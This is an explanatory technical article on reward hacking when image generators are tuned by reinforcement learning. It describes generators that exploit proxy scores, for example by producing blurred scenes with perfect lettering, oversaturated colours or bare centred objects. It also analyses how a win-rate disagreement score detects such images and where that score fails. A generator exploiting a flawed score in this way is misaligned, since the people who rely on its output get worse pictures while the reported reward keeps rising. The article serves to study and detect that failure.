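# Using auxiliary reward models to detect unreliable learned rewards when training image generators

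## How image generators are trained on scores, and how the scores fail

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images. Many then tune it by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic scorer grades the generator's pictures and the training procedure adjusts the network to make high-scoring pictures more likely. The scorer only approximates human judgement, so with enough training the scores can keep rising while the pictures get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking. An auxiliary reward model is another scorer, which the training does not maximise. Developers run it on the same pictures to find the ones whose training score they should not trust.

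Tuning of this kind has spread fast. In *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) count more than 200 papers since mid-2025 on a single family of methods.

### From noise to picture

Most current generators are diffusion models or flow models, and both make a picture by removing noise in small steps. Flow models now dominate, and their training is simple enough to write down, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, do. Take a real image $x_0$ and a sample of pure random noise $x_1$, and blend them in a proportion $t$ between 0 and 1:

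$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

The network receives the blend, the value of $t$ and the prompt, and has to predict the direction from image to noise, $v = x_1 - x_0$. Its error is the squared distance between the prediction and that target. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and moves against the predicted direction, a little at a time, until no noise remains. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an openly available flow model that turns up in many of these experiments, takes 40 such steps by default. (Diffusion models differ in the mathematics of how the noise goes in and comes out, but for reward training the difference hardly matters.)

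That objective doesn't measure whether the picture has the right number of giraffes or whether anyone would want to look at it.

### Learned rewards and rule-based rewards

A reward model takes a prompt and a picture and returns a score. People could in principle supply the scores, but collecting human feedback during training is impractical (*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, 2026). For example, in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) generated 1,152 pictures per round for 150 rounds, about 173,000 in all, and every one needed a score before the run could continue.

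Learned rewards come from human comparisons. People look at two pictures made for the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers fit a network whose scores predict those choices. The usual recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that people prefer picture A to picture B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds; a lead of one point means about 73 percent. PickScore, HPS (Human Preference Score) and ImageReward are well-known public models trained on human preferences. Ban and colleagues fitted their own to about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare the output of competing models without knowing which is which. The votes cover more than 100 generators.

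Rule-based rewards check one property by program. For lettering, text-recognition software (OCR) reads the picture, and the reward is

$$r = \max\left(1 - \frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\ 0\right)$$

where $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of characters the prompt asks for and $N_e$ is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that would turn the text in the picture into the requested text. One wrong letter in a five-letter word gives 0.8. For counting, an object detector finds the objects and the reward falls in proportion to the miscount, so three giraffes where the prompt asks for four earn 0.75. Detector checks of this kind, which also cover colours and positions, make up a benchmark named GenEval.

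Learned and rule-based rewards are both proxy rewards, scores that training maximises in place of the true reward. The true reward is the quality people actually want, which nobody measures during training. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) attributes the weaknesses of the two kinds to different causes. A learned reward is accurate only for images that resemble its own training data, whereas a rule-based reward can measure its one property correctly and miss everything else in the image.

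### One step of training

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) began as a method for language models. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model being trained. Flow-GRPO adapts the method to flow models, and one step works as follows.

The generator makes a group of pictures for one prompt. He and colleagues use 24 in their experiments. An ordinary flow model always turns the same starting noise into the same picture, which leaves little to explore, so Flow-GRPO adds randomness at every denoising step in a way that preserves the overall distribution of pictures. He and colleagues start the whole group from the same noise, so the differences between its pictures come from the randomness added during denoising. Training pictures get 10 denoising steps instead of 40 to save computation.

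The scorer then grades the finished pictures, and each receives an advantage, its score relative to the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of picture $i$ and $G$ is the size of the group. Suppose four pictures score 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation about 0.14, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the denoising steps that produced the first picture more probable and those that produced the last less probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any step's probability beyond a narrow band around its old value, which stops one batch from changing the model much.

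Subtracting the mean keeps images from getting higher advantages just because their prompt is easy. Dividing by the standard deviation is more of a problem because it can amplify noise. If the four scores were 0.801, 0.800, 0.800 and 0.799, the highest and lowest would still get advantages of +1.41 and −1.41, as before, although the differences are now almost certainly noise in the scorer. He and colleagues find that image rewards within a group are often this close together. When they dropped the division from a text-recognition run, text accuracy fell only from 0.93 to 0.92, and every quality measure they tracked improved somewhat but stayed below the untuned model's.

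Most developers add a brake as well. The KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, charges the generator for departing from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the generator from before the tuning began:

$$J_\beta(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\tilde{R}\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$\tilde{R}$ is the proxy reward, $\pi_\theta$ is the generator being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly divergence from the reference model is penalized. The divergence takes little computation for a flow model, because at each denoising step it reduces to the squared difference between the directions the two networks predict, multiplied by a weight that depends on the noise level.

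Researchers disagree about how much the penalty helps. Liu and colleagues trained on the GenEval reward with and without it and reached an accuracy of 0.95 both ways. Image quality, as measured automatically by DeQA, fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty but only to 4.01 with it. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, report that the penalty mostly slows training, and that images from runs with and without it have much the same faults once the rewards are comparable. Their comparison is qualitative and hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' figures. But those figures come from a carefully tuned $\beta$, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty lengthens training and that reward hacking still occurs on some prompts. The delay was considerable in a text-recognition run by He and colleagues, where accuracy after 600 steps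 was 0.86 with a mild penalty and 0.92 without one.

### What counts as reward hacking

He and colleagues define the failure by comparison with the reference model. Write $J(\pi, R)$ for the average reward that a generator $\pi$ earns under the true reward $R$. The proxy $\tilde{R}$ is hackable if

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R) \quad \text{for some } \pi \in \arg\max_\pi J(\pi, \tilde{R})$$

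In words, some generator that gets the highest possible proxy score is worse, by the standard people care about, than the model before tuning. An imperfect generator doesn't count if it is at least as good as that model.

The definition of reward hacking comes from *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), which includes a condition that He and colleagues leave out: a score is a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward on the reference model's own behaviour. Without this condition, maximising the true reward with its sign flipped would count as reward hacking, even though that score was never a proxy. One of the paper's examples is a traffic simulator that uses average speed as a proxy for short journeys. The two are correlated under ordinary driving, but maximising speed hard enough leads the autonomous cars to block the motorway on-ramps, so that traffic on the main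 road flows freely while the cars on the ramps never reach their destinations.

The failure is easy to miss because early in training, high proxy scores do tend to accompany quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens later as Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In its account, strong optimisation pushes the generator towards images that were rare in the scorer's training data, where the score depends mainly on superficial features that usually accompany quality.

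Nobody can check the inequality directly because $R$ is unavailable, so *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) uses a working version, in which scores go up while people judge the pictures worse. Researchers often replace the people with a held-out scorer, which is not used in training. Strong recent generators still fail this test. Ban and colleagues tuned Ideogram 4, the best open model on Arena's leaderboard at the time, on a preference reward, and added a text-recognition reward to protect its lettering. Even at the best of five checkpoints, a separate AI judge chose the tuned model's picture over the original's only 27 percent of the time when the preference reward was their own, and 33 percent when it was PickScore. They also tuned FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter model, on a preference reward alone. Its best checkpoint was roughly level with the original,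 and after that the reward kept rising while quality declined.

### How each kind of reward goes wrong

Text recognition is the clearest example. He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a text-recognition reward for 600 steps with no KL penalty, and text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.93. But when prompted for a storefront with the word "GARDO" on it, the tuned model renders the word in a noisy, unrealistic picture with a blurred background. On a general set of prompts, the score from HPSv3, a preference model not used in training, fell from 9.70 to 8.11, and an aesthetic score fell from 5.07 to 4.67. The reward uses edit distance, which depends only on the text, so it did not penalize the degraded background. Wang and colleagues note that a model can also earn this reward by putting gigantic text across the scene.

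Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared reward types by training one generator, Janus-Pro, separately on four rewards: HPS, an object detector, a vision-language model that judges whether the picture matches the prompt, and HPS combined with the detector. Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours, then oversaturated pictures that no longer looked real. Training on the detector or the prompt-matching model moved the pictures towards bare scenes with the requested object in the middle and little else. These results are roughly what one would predict, since bright colour tends to please voters and an uncluttered object is easy to detect.

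A third failure, distorted or duplicated objects, appeared under every reward, including the combined one. The pictures contained warped tennis rackets, extra limbs, and a human body merging into a bear's head. None of the rewards reliably penalised these structural errors.

Their results also show that ugly pictures and reward hacking in the formal sense can occur without each other. On a benchmark with GPT-4o as judge, HPS training raised the aesthetic score of the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro from 0.55 to 0.65 but lowered its realism score from 0.55 to 0.47, below the starting model. The 1-billion-parameter version improved on both measures with the same training. Perhaps a weak generator has more to gain before the scorer's faults outweigh the improvements.

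Janus-Pro is autoregressive, so it builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. The split between reward types also appears in diffusion and flow models. Liang and colleagues saw training on preference rewards collapse images into a few recurring styles and colours, and training on rule-based rewards strip out backgrounds, often very early in training. *NormGuard* (2026) also reports over-sharpening and unnatural lighting with preference rewards. Ban and colleagues tuned FLUX.2-dev, one of the newest generators, on a mixture of rewards and audited 205 of its failures. They repeatedly found garbled text that nobody had requested and a drift towards cinematic photorealism, even where the prompt named an illustrator's style.

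Training on a score can make a generator's images less varied, a fault that can't be seen in any single image. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, training on PickScore without a KL penalty left image quality intact, but different starting noises began to produce nearly identical images.

### A second opinion

The KL penalty cannot tell a deserved score from an undeserved one. He and colleagues show this with the distribution that a generator would reach if it maximised the penalised objective perfectly. For two pictures $x^1$ and $x^2$ that the reference model produces equally often, the tuned model's preference between them would be

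$$\frac{p^*(x^1)}{p^*(x^2)} = \exp\left(\frac{\tilde{R}(x^1) - \tilde{R}(x^2)}{\beta}\right)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 0.2 on the proxy makes the first picture about seven times as likely as the second. This is the intended effect if people would also rank the first picture higher. But if the proxy overrates the first picture and people would rank it lower, the generator makes the worse picture about seven times as often as the better one. A larger $\beta$ shrinks this factor but doesn't reverse it.

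The auxiliary scorers are meant to find those pictures without access to the true reward. Rewards of different types fail differently, so a picture that exploits one will often gain nothing on another. For example, a blurred storefront with perfect lettering scores well on text recognition and badly on a model of aesthetic appeal. A picture that scores high on the proxy and on nothing else is therefore suspect. This inference is weaker for faults like the duplicated limbs, which every reward Hong and colleagues tried failed to detect. To measure the mismatch, He and colleagues compute a disagreement score $U$ for each picture by comparing its standing on the proxy with its average standing on the auxiliary scorers.

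## Computing the disagreement score from win rates within a batch

The idea behind $U$ comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and cannot try new ones. The system has to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring, but its estimates are unreliable for actions that rarely appear in the records. If an estimate is too high, the system may choose that action over better ones. Developers therefore want to know which estimates are unreliable.

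### From an ensemble to a set of scorers

One way to find out is to train several estimators and see whether they agree. *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which He and colleagues cite as their inspiration, uses ten neural networks with the same architecture and different random starting weights. Each network is a Q-function, written $Q^k(s,a)$, which estimates the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Where the records are plentiful, the ten networks learn similar answers. Elsewhere nothing in the data pulls them together, and their answers depend largely on how they started. The measure of uncertainty is the standard deviation of the answers around their mean $\bar{Q}$:

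$$\mathcal{U}(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(Q^k(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s,a)\big)^2}$$

The method uses this spread as a penalty when it estimates the value of an action, so unfamiliar actions look worse.

The spread is useful only if the networks differ. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a simple ensemble has very little diversity in practice, even when each network learns from a separate part of the data. The spread then understates the uncertainty, and the system still takes unfamiliar actions.

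He and colleagues adapt the idea to image generation by treating a partly denoised picture as a state and the slightly cleaner picture that replaces it as an action, so the action fully determines the next state. Only the finished picture receives a reward. A value function $V(s)$, which estimates the final reward from a partly denoised picture, can therefore replace the Q-function, and the uncertainty becomes the standard deviation of $K$ value functions. Training all $K$ from scratch would be impractical for a large generator, because they would have to score every kind of picture at every stage of denoising. He and colleagues instead run ready-made reward models on the finished pictures.

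The stated reason for not using an ensemble of value functions is cost. Arguably a better reason is that value functions trained to predict the proxy reward would also learn its mistakes. For example, text recognition gives 1.00 to the storefront with perfect lettering and a blurred background. Every well-trained member of the ensemble would predict 1.00, so the spread would be close to zero on the kind of image the check is meant to find. The spread measures uncertainty about what the proxy's score will be, whereas scorers built for other purposes provide some information about whether the image deserves that score.

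The replacement also changes what a disagreement means. Ten networks trained towards one target disagree mainly because they lack data. A text-recognition program and a model of visual appeal can disagree when both are right, since a plain sign with perfect lettering should get a perfect score for text and a middling one for appeal. He and colleagues call $U$ an uncertainty, and Liu and colleagues' survey lists the method under uncertainty regularisation, but "disagreement" is more accurate.

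Ready-made scorers also don't share a scale. On pictures from the untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Aesthetic (a model of visual appeal) averages 5.07, ImageReward 0.83 and PickScore 22.40. The standard deviation of these raw scores would mostly reflect their different scales. To avoid this, He and colleagues compare ranks.

### The calculation

Take a batch of $B$ images and let $y_i$ be the score that one scorer gives to image $i$. The within-batch win rate counts how many of the other images it beats on that scorer, divided by $B$:

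$$w(y_i) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}(y_i > y_j)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. An image cannot beat itself, so the best possible win rate is $(B-1)/B$, or 0.8 in a batch of five. The disagreement score is the win rate on the proxy reward $\tilde{R}$ minus the average win rate on the $K$ auxiliary scorers $\hat{R}_1, \dots, \hat{R}_K$:

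$$U_i = w\big(\tilde{R}(x_i)\big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{n=1}^{K} w\big(\hat{R}_n(x_i)\big)$$

He and colleagues use two auxiliary scorers, Aesthetic and ImageReward. Suppose the proxy is text recognition and the prompt asks for a sign with twenty characters on it. Five images might come out like this:

| Image | Text recognition | Aesthetic | ImageReward | $w$, text | $w$, Aesthetic | $w$, ImageReward | $U$ |
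|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 4.2 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 5.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Image 1 has flawless lettering but ranks last on both auxiliary scorers, so its disagreement score is 0.8, the highest possible in a batch of five. Image 2 has one wrong character, but it ranks the same on all three scorers, so its disagreement score is zero. Image 4 is the reverse of image 1, with four wrong characters but the top rank on both auxiliary scorers.

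Now suppose images 2 and 3 also spell the sign correctly, so the first three text scores are all 1.00. Each of these three images beats only images 4 and 5, so its win rate on the proxy is 0.4. The disagreement scores become 0.4, −0.2, 0, −0.6 and −0.2.

Image 1's score has halved even though the image has not changed. The inequality in the formula is strict, so neither image wins a tie. Image 2's lettering improved, but its proxy win rate fell from 0.6 to 0.4 because it no longer beats image 3.

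Ties are common with rule-based rewards. A five-letter word such as "GARDO" allows only six different text-recognition rewards, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. At least 36 of the 276 pairs in a group of 24 images must therefore be tied, and the number grows as the generator's spelling improves. Once all 24 images are correct, every proxy win rate is zero and $U$ is the negative of the average auxiliary win rate. The image with the highest $U$ is then the one with the lowest average auxiliary win rate. That image may well be ugly, but the proxy did not rank it above the others.

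A developer can reduce this effect by counting a tie as half a win, as is usual in rank statistics. The three tied images then get 0.6 each on the proxy, and the disagreement scores are 0.6, 0, 0.2, −0.6 and −0.2. The formula of He and colleagues does not include this rule.

### What the ranks keep and what they lose

Applying a strictly increasing function to a scorer's outputs does not change $U$. If $f$ is strictly increasing, then $f(y_i) > f(y_j)$ exactly when $y_i > y_j$, so every comparison and win rate stays the same. Doubling ImageReward, adding 100 to PickScore or taking the exponential of either has no effect. A text-recognition program can therefore be compared with a preference model without calibrating one against the other. Rounding and clipping can change $U$ because they can turn unequal scores into ties, and the text-recognition reward clips at zero.

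The score also has a sign, unlike a standard deviation. In the table, the three win rates have a standard deviation of 0.38 for image 1 and 0.28 for image 4, so a measure of spread would single out both. Only image 1 is a candidate for reward hacking, because image 4 has a below-average proxy reward and training is already making it less likely. Auxiliary win rates are never negative, so $U_i$ can't exceed the image's win rate on the proxy. An image with $U_i$ above 0.5 must therefore beat more than half of its batch on the proxy reward, which is the score that training maximises.

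Averaging over the auxiliary scorers hides their disagreements with each other. An image that ranks last on Aesthetic and first on ImageReward has the same average win rate as one that ranks in the middle on both. With only two auxiliary scorers, a high win rate on one can largely cancel the warning from a low win rate on the other.

Ranking discards the size of the differences between scores. If image 1 had scored 4.99 on Aesthetic and 0.39 on ImageReward, it would have narrowly missed fourth place on each, and its $U$ would still be 0.8. Images in a group are often close in quality, and their order then depends largely on noise in the scorers. Suppose a proxy and two auxiliary scorers each independently ranked 24 images of equal quality at random. On average, almost two of the 24 would get a disagreement score above 0.5. A high $U$ in such a group is due to chance, and $U$ alone is not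 enough to distinguish this group from one containing an image whose proxy reward really is unreliable.

### Why the average says nothing about hacking

It is tempting to average $U$ over a batch and watch whether it rises as training goes on. The average turns out to depend only on ties. To see why, add up the win rates of all the images on one scorer. Each pair of images contributes one win if the scores differ and none if they tie. There are $B(B-1)/2$ pairs, so with $T$ tied pairs

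$$\sum_{i=1}^{B} w(y_i) = \frac{1}{B}\left(\frac{B(B-1)}{2} - T\right)$$

Dividing by $B$ gives the mean win rate, $(B-1)/(2B) - T/B^2$. The auxiliary scorers are neural networks whose outputs almost never coincide exactly, so for them $T = 0$ and the mean win rate is $(B-1)/(2B)$. Subtract it from the proxy's mean, and everything cancels except the ties:

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} U_i = -\frac{T}{B^2}$$

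In the first version of the example $T = 0$ and the five scores sum to zero. In the second, three pairs tie, and the mean is $-3/25 = -0.12$. For a group of 24 with every word spelled correctly it would be $-276/576$, or about −0.48. (If the auxiliary scorers have ties too, the numerator becomes their average number of ties minus the proxy's. Counting ties as half a win makes the mean exactly zero in every case.)

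GARDO uses the mean of $U$ to decide whether to penalise a larger or smaller share of the images. By the identity, that share changes with how often the proxy gives equal scores, rather than with how often the generator exploits the proxy.

$U$ also cannot show that the batch as a whole has become worse, because it depends only on how the images rank against each other. If every Aesthetic score for the five images fell by 2 points and every ImageReward score by 1.5, all five would be much worse by the auxiliary scorers' standards, but their order and their values of $U$ would stay the same. Similarly, if the generator has learned to give every picture a blurred background, the pictures are still ranked from first to last, and $U$ picks out those that are worst relative to the others.

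Raw averages can reveal such a shift. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* tracks one prompt through a training run. Human experts judged that reward hacking began at step 200 and traced it to HPS, one of the rewards in use. Between steps 100 and 500, the average HPS score fell from 0.256 to 0.224, and the average score from CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, fell from 0.288 to 0.159. Win rates computed separately at each step would have had the same average throughout.

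Comparing each prompt's pictures with earlier pictures for the same prompt would be a better alarm than a fixed minimum for the raw score. At step 300 of the same experiments, three prompts had average CLIP scores of 0.22, 0.14 and 0.30. The gap between the highest and lowest of these is wider than the first prompt's whole decline over 400 steps.

### One prompt or several

Differences between prompts also affect the choice of batch. He and colleagues define the win rate "within a batch of size $B$", which could mean a mix of pictures of quite different things, since a training step uses several prompts. Their pseudocode is more specific. It computes $U$ separately for each prompt, from the $G$ images made for that prompt, and takes the threshold from the same $G$ values. With their settings, $B$ is then 24. (They also list a training batch size of 6 without explaining what it counts.) Anyone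 who wants to reproduce the published figures should check the project's public code repository to see which images enter the comparison and how the code handles ties.

Comparing within one prompt is the safer reading, because prompts differ in the scores they allow. To show this, *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and scored them with ICT, a text-matching model. The highest scores differed from prompt to prompt. In the paper's notation, $\mathcal{F}_i$ is the set of acceptable pictures for prompt $i$, and the claim is that for some pairs of prompts

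$$\sup_{x \in \mathcal{F}_i} R(x) \neq \sup_{x \in \mathcal{F}_j} R(x)$$

where the supremum is the best score that any acceptable picture can reach. The paper goes on to argue that aiming every prompt at one common target causes reward hacking, because some prompts can reach the target only with unacceptable pictures. That step is doubtful for the loss function it analyses, which is a constant minus a weighted sum of rewards. The constant has no effect on the gradient, so training pushes in the same direction whatever the target is. But the differences between prompts are measured, and they are all that matters here.

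The paper's figures for two of its prompts show how badly a mixed batch can go wrong:

| Scorer | First prompt, mean (standard deviation) | Second prompt, mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.2205 (0.03) | 0.1421 (0.04) |
| HPS | 0.2449 (0.007) | 0.2661 (0.01) |

The first prompt's images score higher on CLIP and lower on HPS than the second's. Suppose a developer trains on CLIP, uses HPS as the only auxiliary scorer and pools equal numbers of images from the two prompts. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, an image from the first prompt outscores one from the second about 94 percent of the time on CLIP and about 4 percent of the time on HPS. The average $U$ would be about +0.45 for the first prompt's images and −0.45 for the second's. Nearly all the flagged images would come from the first prompt, whether or not any of that prompt's images were hacked. If the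 developer computed win rates within each prompt instead, both averages would be zero.

Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change $U$ within that prompt's group, but it changes the ranking in a mixed batch. A text-recognition reward has the same problem because a prompt that asks for one short word will usually yield more perfect scores than one that asks for a paragraph. In a mixed batch, the short word's images would look suspicious only because the word is easy to spell.

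If the generator has learned to exploit the proxy on only one prompt, pooling images across prompts might make all the images for that prompt stand out, whereas within their own group they can only be compared with each other. But the pooled score cannot distinguish this from an ordinary difference between prompts. A group of 24 also gives reasonably fine ranks, in steps of about 0.04. With a group of eight, the steps would be 0.125, and one lucky comparison would count for three times as much.

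### Standardised scores

Ranking isn't the only way to put scorers on a common scale. A developer could subtract each scorer's mean within the group and divide by its standard deviation, just as GRPO does with rewards, and then take the proxy's standardised score minus the average of the auxiliary scorers'. Compare the two methods on the original five images:

| Image | $U$ from win rates | Difference of standardised scores |
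|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.90 |
| 2 | 0.0 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.06 |
| 4 | −0.6 | −1.32 |
| 5 | −0.2 | −1.62 |

Both methods pick out image 1. They differ on image 5, whose lettering is far worse than in the other images, because the standardised text score reflects how far behind it is, while the ranks show only that it came last. Ties also affect standardised scores less. When the first three text scores are all 1.00, image 1's value falls from 2.90 to 2.59 with standardised scores, whereas its $U$ falls by half.

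Standardised scores keep less information about the size of differences than one might expect. In the near-miss case, with image 1 at 4.99 on Aesthetic and 0.39 on ImageReward, its standardised difference is still 2.15, because the standard deviation shrank along with the gap. A group of nearly identical pictures therefore gets large values from tiny differences, much as it does with ranks. One badly broken picture inflates the standard deviation and pushes the others' scores together, while in a ranking it can only take last place. Standardised scores also always average to zero in every group, so they can't reveal a problem with the batch as a whole either.

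To keep the sizes of the score differences, the developer needs a baseline from outside the group. The developer could generate pictures for each prompt with the reference model before training starts, then measure every later score against their mean and standard deviation. A proxy score three standard deviations above the mean with auxiliary scores two below would then mean the same thing at any point in training, and the developer could detect when every picture in a group had deteriorated. Generating these pictures takes extra computation. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* generated 50 pictures per prompt in advance for a different purpose, which took two hours, about 12 percent of its total training time. Win rates need no such preparation, and a few extreme scores have little effect on them, so they are a reasonable default for choosing the most suspect pictures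 within one group.

### Win rates as the reward itself

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, also use win rates within a group, but they make the win rate the reward. A vision-language model called UnifiedReward-Think looks at two pictures at a time and chooses the better one. The reward of picture $i$ is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}(x_i \succ x_j)$$

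Here $x_i \succ x_j$ means that the judge prefers picture $i$ to picture $j$. Dividing by $G-1$, rather than by $B$ as He and colleagues do, lets the best picture reach a win rate of 1 and has no other important effect. The win rates then replace the scores in the usual advantage formula.

The aim is to fix what Wang and colleagues call the illusory advantage, the noise that GRPO amplifies when it divides nearly equal scores by their small standard deviation. In their runs, training on HPSv2 made pictures oversaturated, and training on UnifiedReward, which grades single pictures, made them unnaturally dark. They argue that shrinking or clipping the advantages would only slow these changes, because training would still optimize for unreliable increases in the score.

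They tuned FLUX.1-dev, an open flow model, on 5,000 prompts with eight pictures per prompt, and tested it on UniGenBench, a set of 600 prompts on which Gemini 2.5 Pro judges whether each requested element is present:

| Training reward | UniGenBench score | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 61.3 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.8 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.6 | 6.31 |
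| Pairwise win rate | 69.5 | 6.52 |

The improvement is large, but the explanation for it is only partly convincing. Wang and colleagues say that win rates help because they spread out between 0 and 1 and so have more variance than raw scores. But the advantage formula divides by the standard deviation in both cases, so the advantages always have a standard deviation of one. With eight pictures and a judge whose choices are consistent, the win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. The top picture therefore always gets an advantage of +1.53, even if it is barely better than the next, so win rates can still produce an illusory advantage.

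The quality of the ordering probably helps more. Deciding which of two similar pictures is better is easier than giving each a well-calibrated score, as Wang and colleagues also argue. But UnifiedReward-Think may simply be a better judge than the scorers it replaced, and we can't separate that from the effect of using win rates with the table alone. We could separate them by converting UnifiedReward's single-picture scores into ranks and training on those.

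The Aesthetic column is weak evidence that Pref-GRPO removed the reward hacking. Training on HPSv2 raised the Aesthetic, PickScore and ImageReward scores above the untuned model's, although Wang and colleagues describe the resulting pictures as oversaturated. If oversaturation didn't lower those scores, perhaps because the scorers reward some of the same features as HPSv2, a higher score for Pref-GRPO doesn't show that its pictures aren't oversaturated.

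He and colleagues object that Pref-GRPO works only with preference models and that the comparisons take a lot of computation. The win rates in $U$ avoid both problems because they come from sorting existing scores, which can come from any scorer that outputs a number, including a text-recognition program. Pref-GRPO trains the generator to maximise its win rate under one judge, so an image that the judge wrongly prefers earns a high reward. $U$ instead compares an image's win rate under the reward being maximised with its win rates under scorers that training doesn't maximise. A developer can combine the two methods by using Pref-GRPO's win rate as the proxy term in $U$, provided that the auxiliary win rates are also divided by $G-1$.

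## Choosing the auxiliary scorers

A hacked picture gets a high $U$ only if the developer picks auxiliary scorers that rank it low. He et al. chose Aesthetic and ImageReward because both are small and add almost no computation. That is a good reason to prefer them to larger scorers of similar quality, but it does not establish which flaws lower their scores.

The win rates compare pictures made for the same prompt, so a scorer's bias matters only if it changes their scores by different amounts, for instance by raising the score of the picture with the brightest colours.

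### The aesthetic predictor

Aesthetic is short for the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which the non-profit LAION released. CLIP turns the image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content, and a small neural network uses the embedding to predict a rating from 1 to 10. The prompt is not an input, so an attractive photograph of a dog gets the same score whether the prompt was "a dog" or "four giraffes".

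Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced the sources of the training ratings in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*. About 60 percent of the 428,632 training pictures are entries in an online photography contest, with about 210 votes each. Another 34 percent are pictures that AI enthusiasts generated in 2022 with an early version of Stable Diffusion. The remaining 6 percent come from a set of web images that LAION assembled to improve the scoring of pictures containing text. Most pictures in each of these last two sets have only one rating. LAION's founder chose the network design and the weighting of the three sets largely by his own taste. Nothing in this history suggests that the predictor learned to recognize hacked pictures.

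Taylor and colleagues also ran the predictor on two art collections. In WikiArt, a set of 81,444 mostly western works, the median score was 5.87 for realism, 5.50 for cubism and 4.96 for abstract expressionism. Developers often treat 6.5 as the threshold for a high-quality image. Of the 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of realistic street scenes, 208 scored at least 6.5, compared with one of the 762 works by Picasso.

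This bias can affect rankings within a single prompt. If a prompt asks for a cubist portrait, Aesthetic will probably rank the least cubist of the 24 pictures highest. Tuned FLUX.2-dev produced pictures that drifted towards photorealism against the prompt. Aesthetic would tend to give pictures like these high win rates, which would lower their $U$.

Biases measured on photographs may not carry over to generated pictures. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, lightened and darkened the skin in 210 photographs of faces in small steps and changed nothing else. The Aesthetic scorer rated the originals near the top and penalised both lightening and darkening. On 54 generated faces, that penalty disappeared and darker skin scored higher. Auxiliary scorers rate only generated pictures, so a developer should measure their biases on generated pictures.

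### Models trained on human comparisons

ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3 each take a prompt and an image and return one number. They differ in their backbone (the pretrained network that a scorer builds on), in the amount of training data and in what the raters were asked to judge. The backbones listed in the table are from Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training*. The data sizes are from Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), *Follow-Your-Preference++*, and the raters' instructions are from Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*.

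| Scorer | Backbone | Training data | What raters judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP | 137,000 comparisons | Match with the prompt, fidelity, harmlessness |
| PickScore | CLIP | Users' choices among over 500,000 pictures | Which picture they personally preferred |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,000 choices | A mixture of aesthetic appeal, match with the prompt and image quality |
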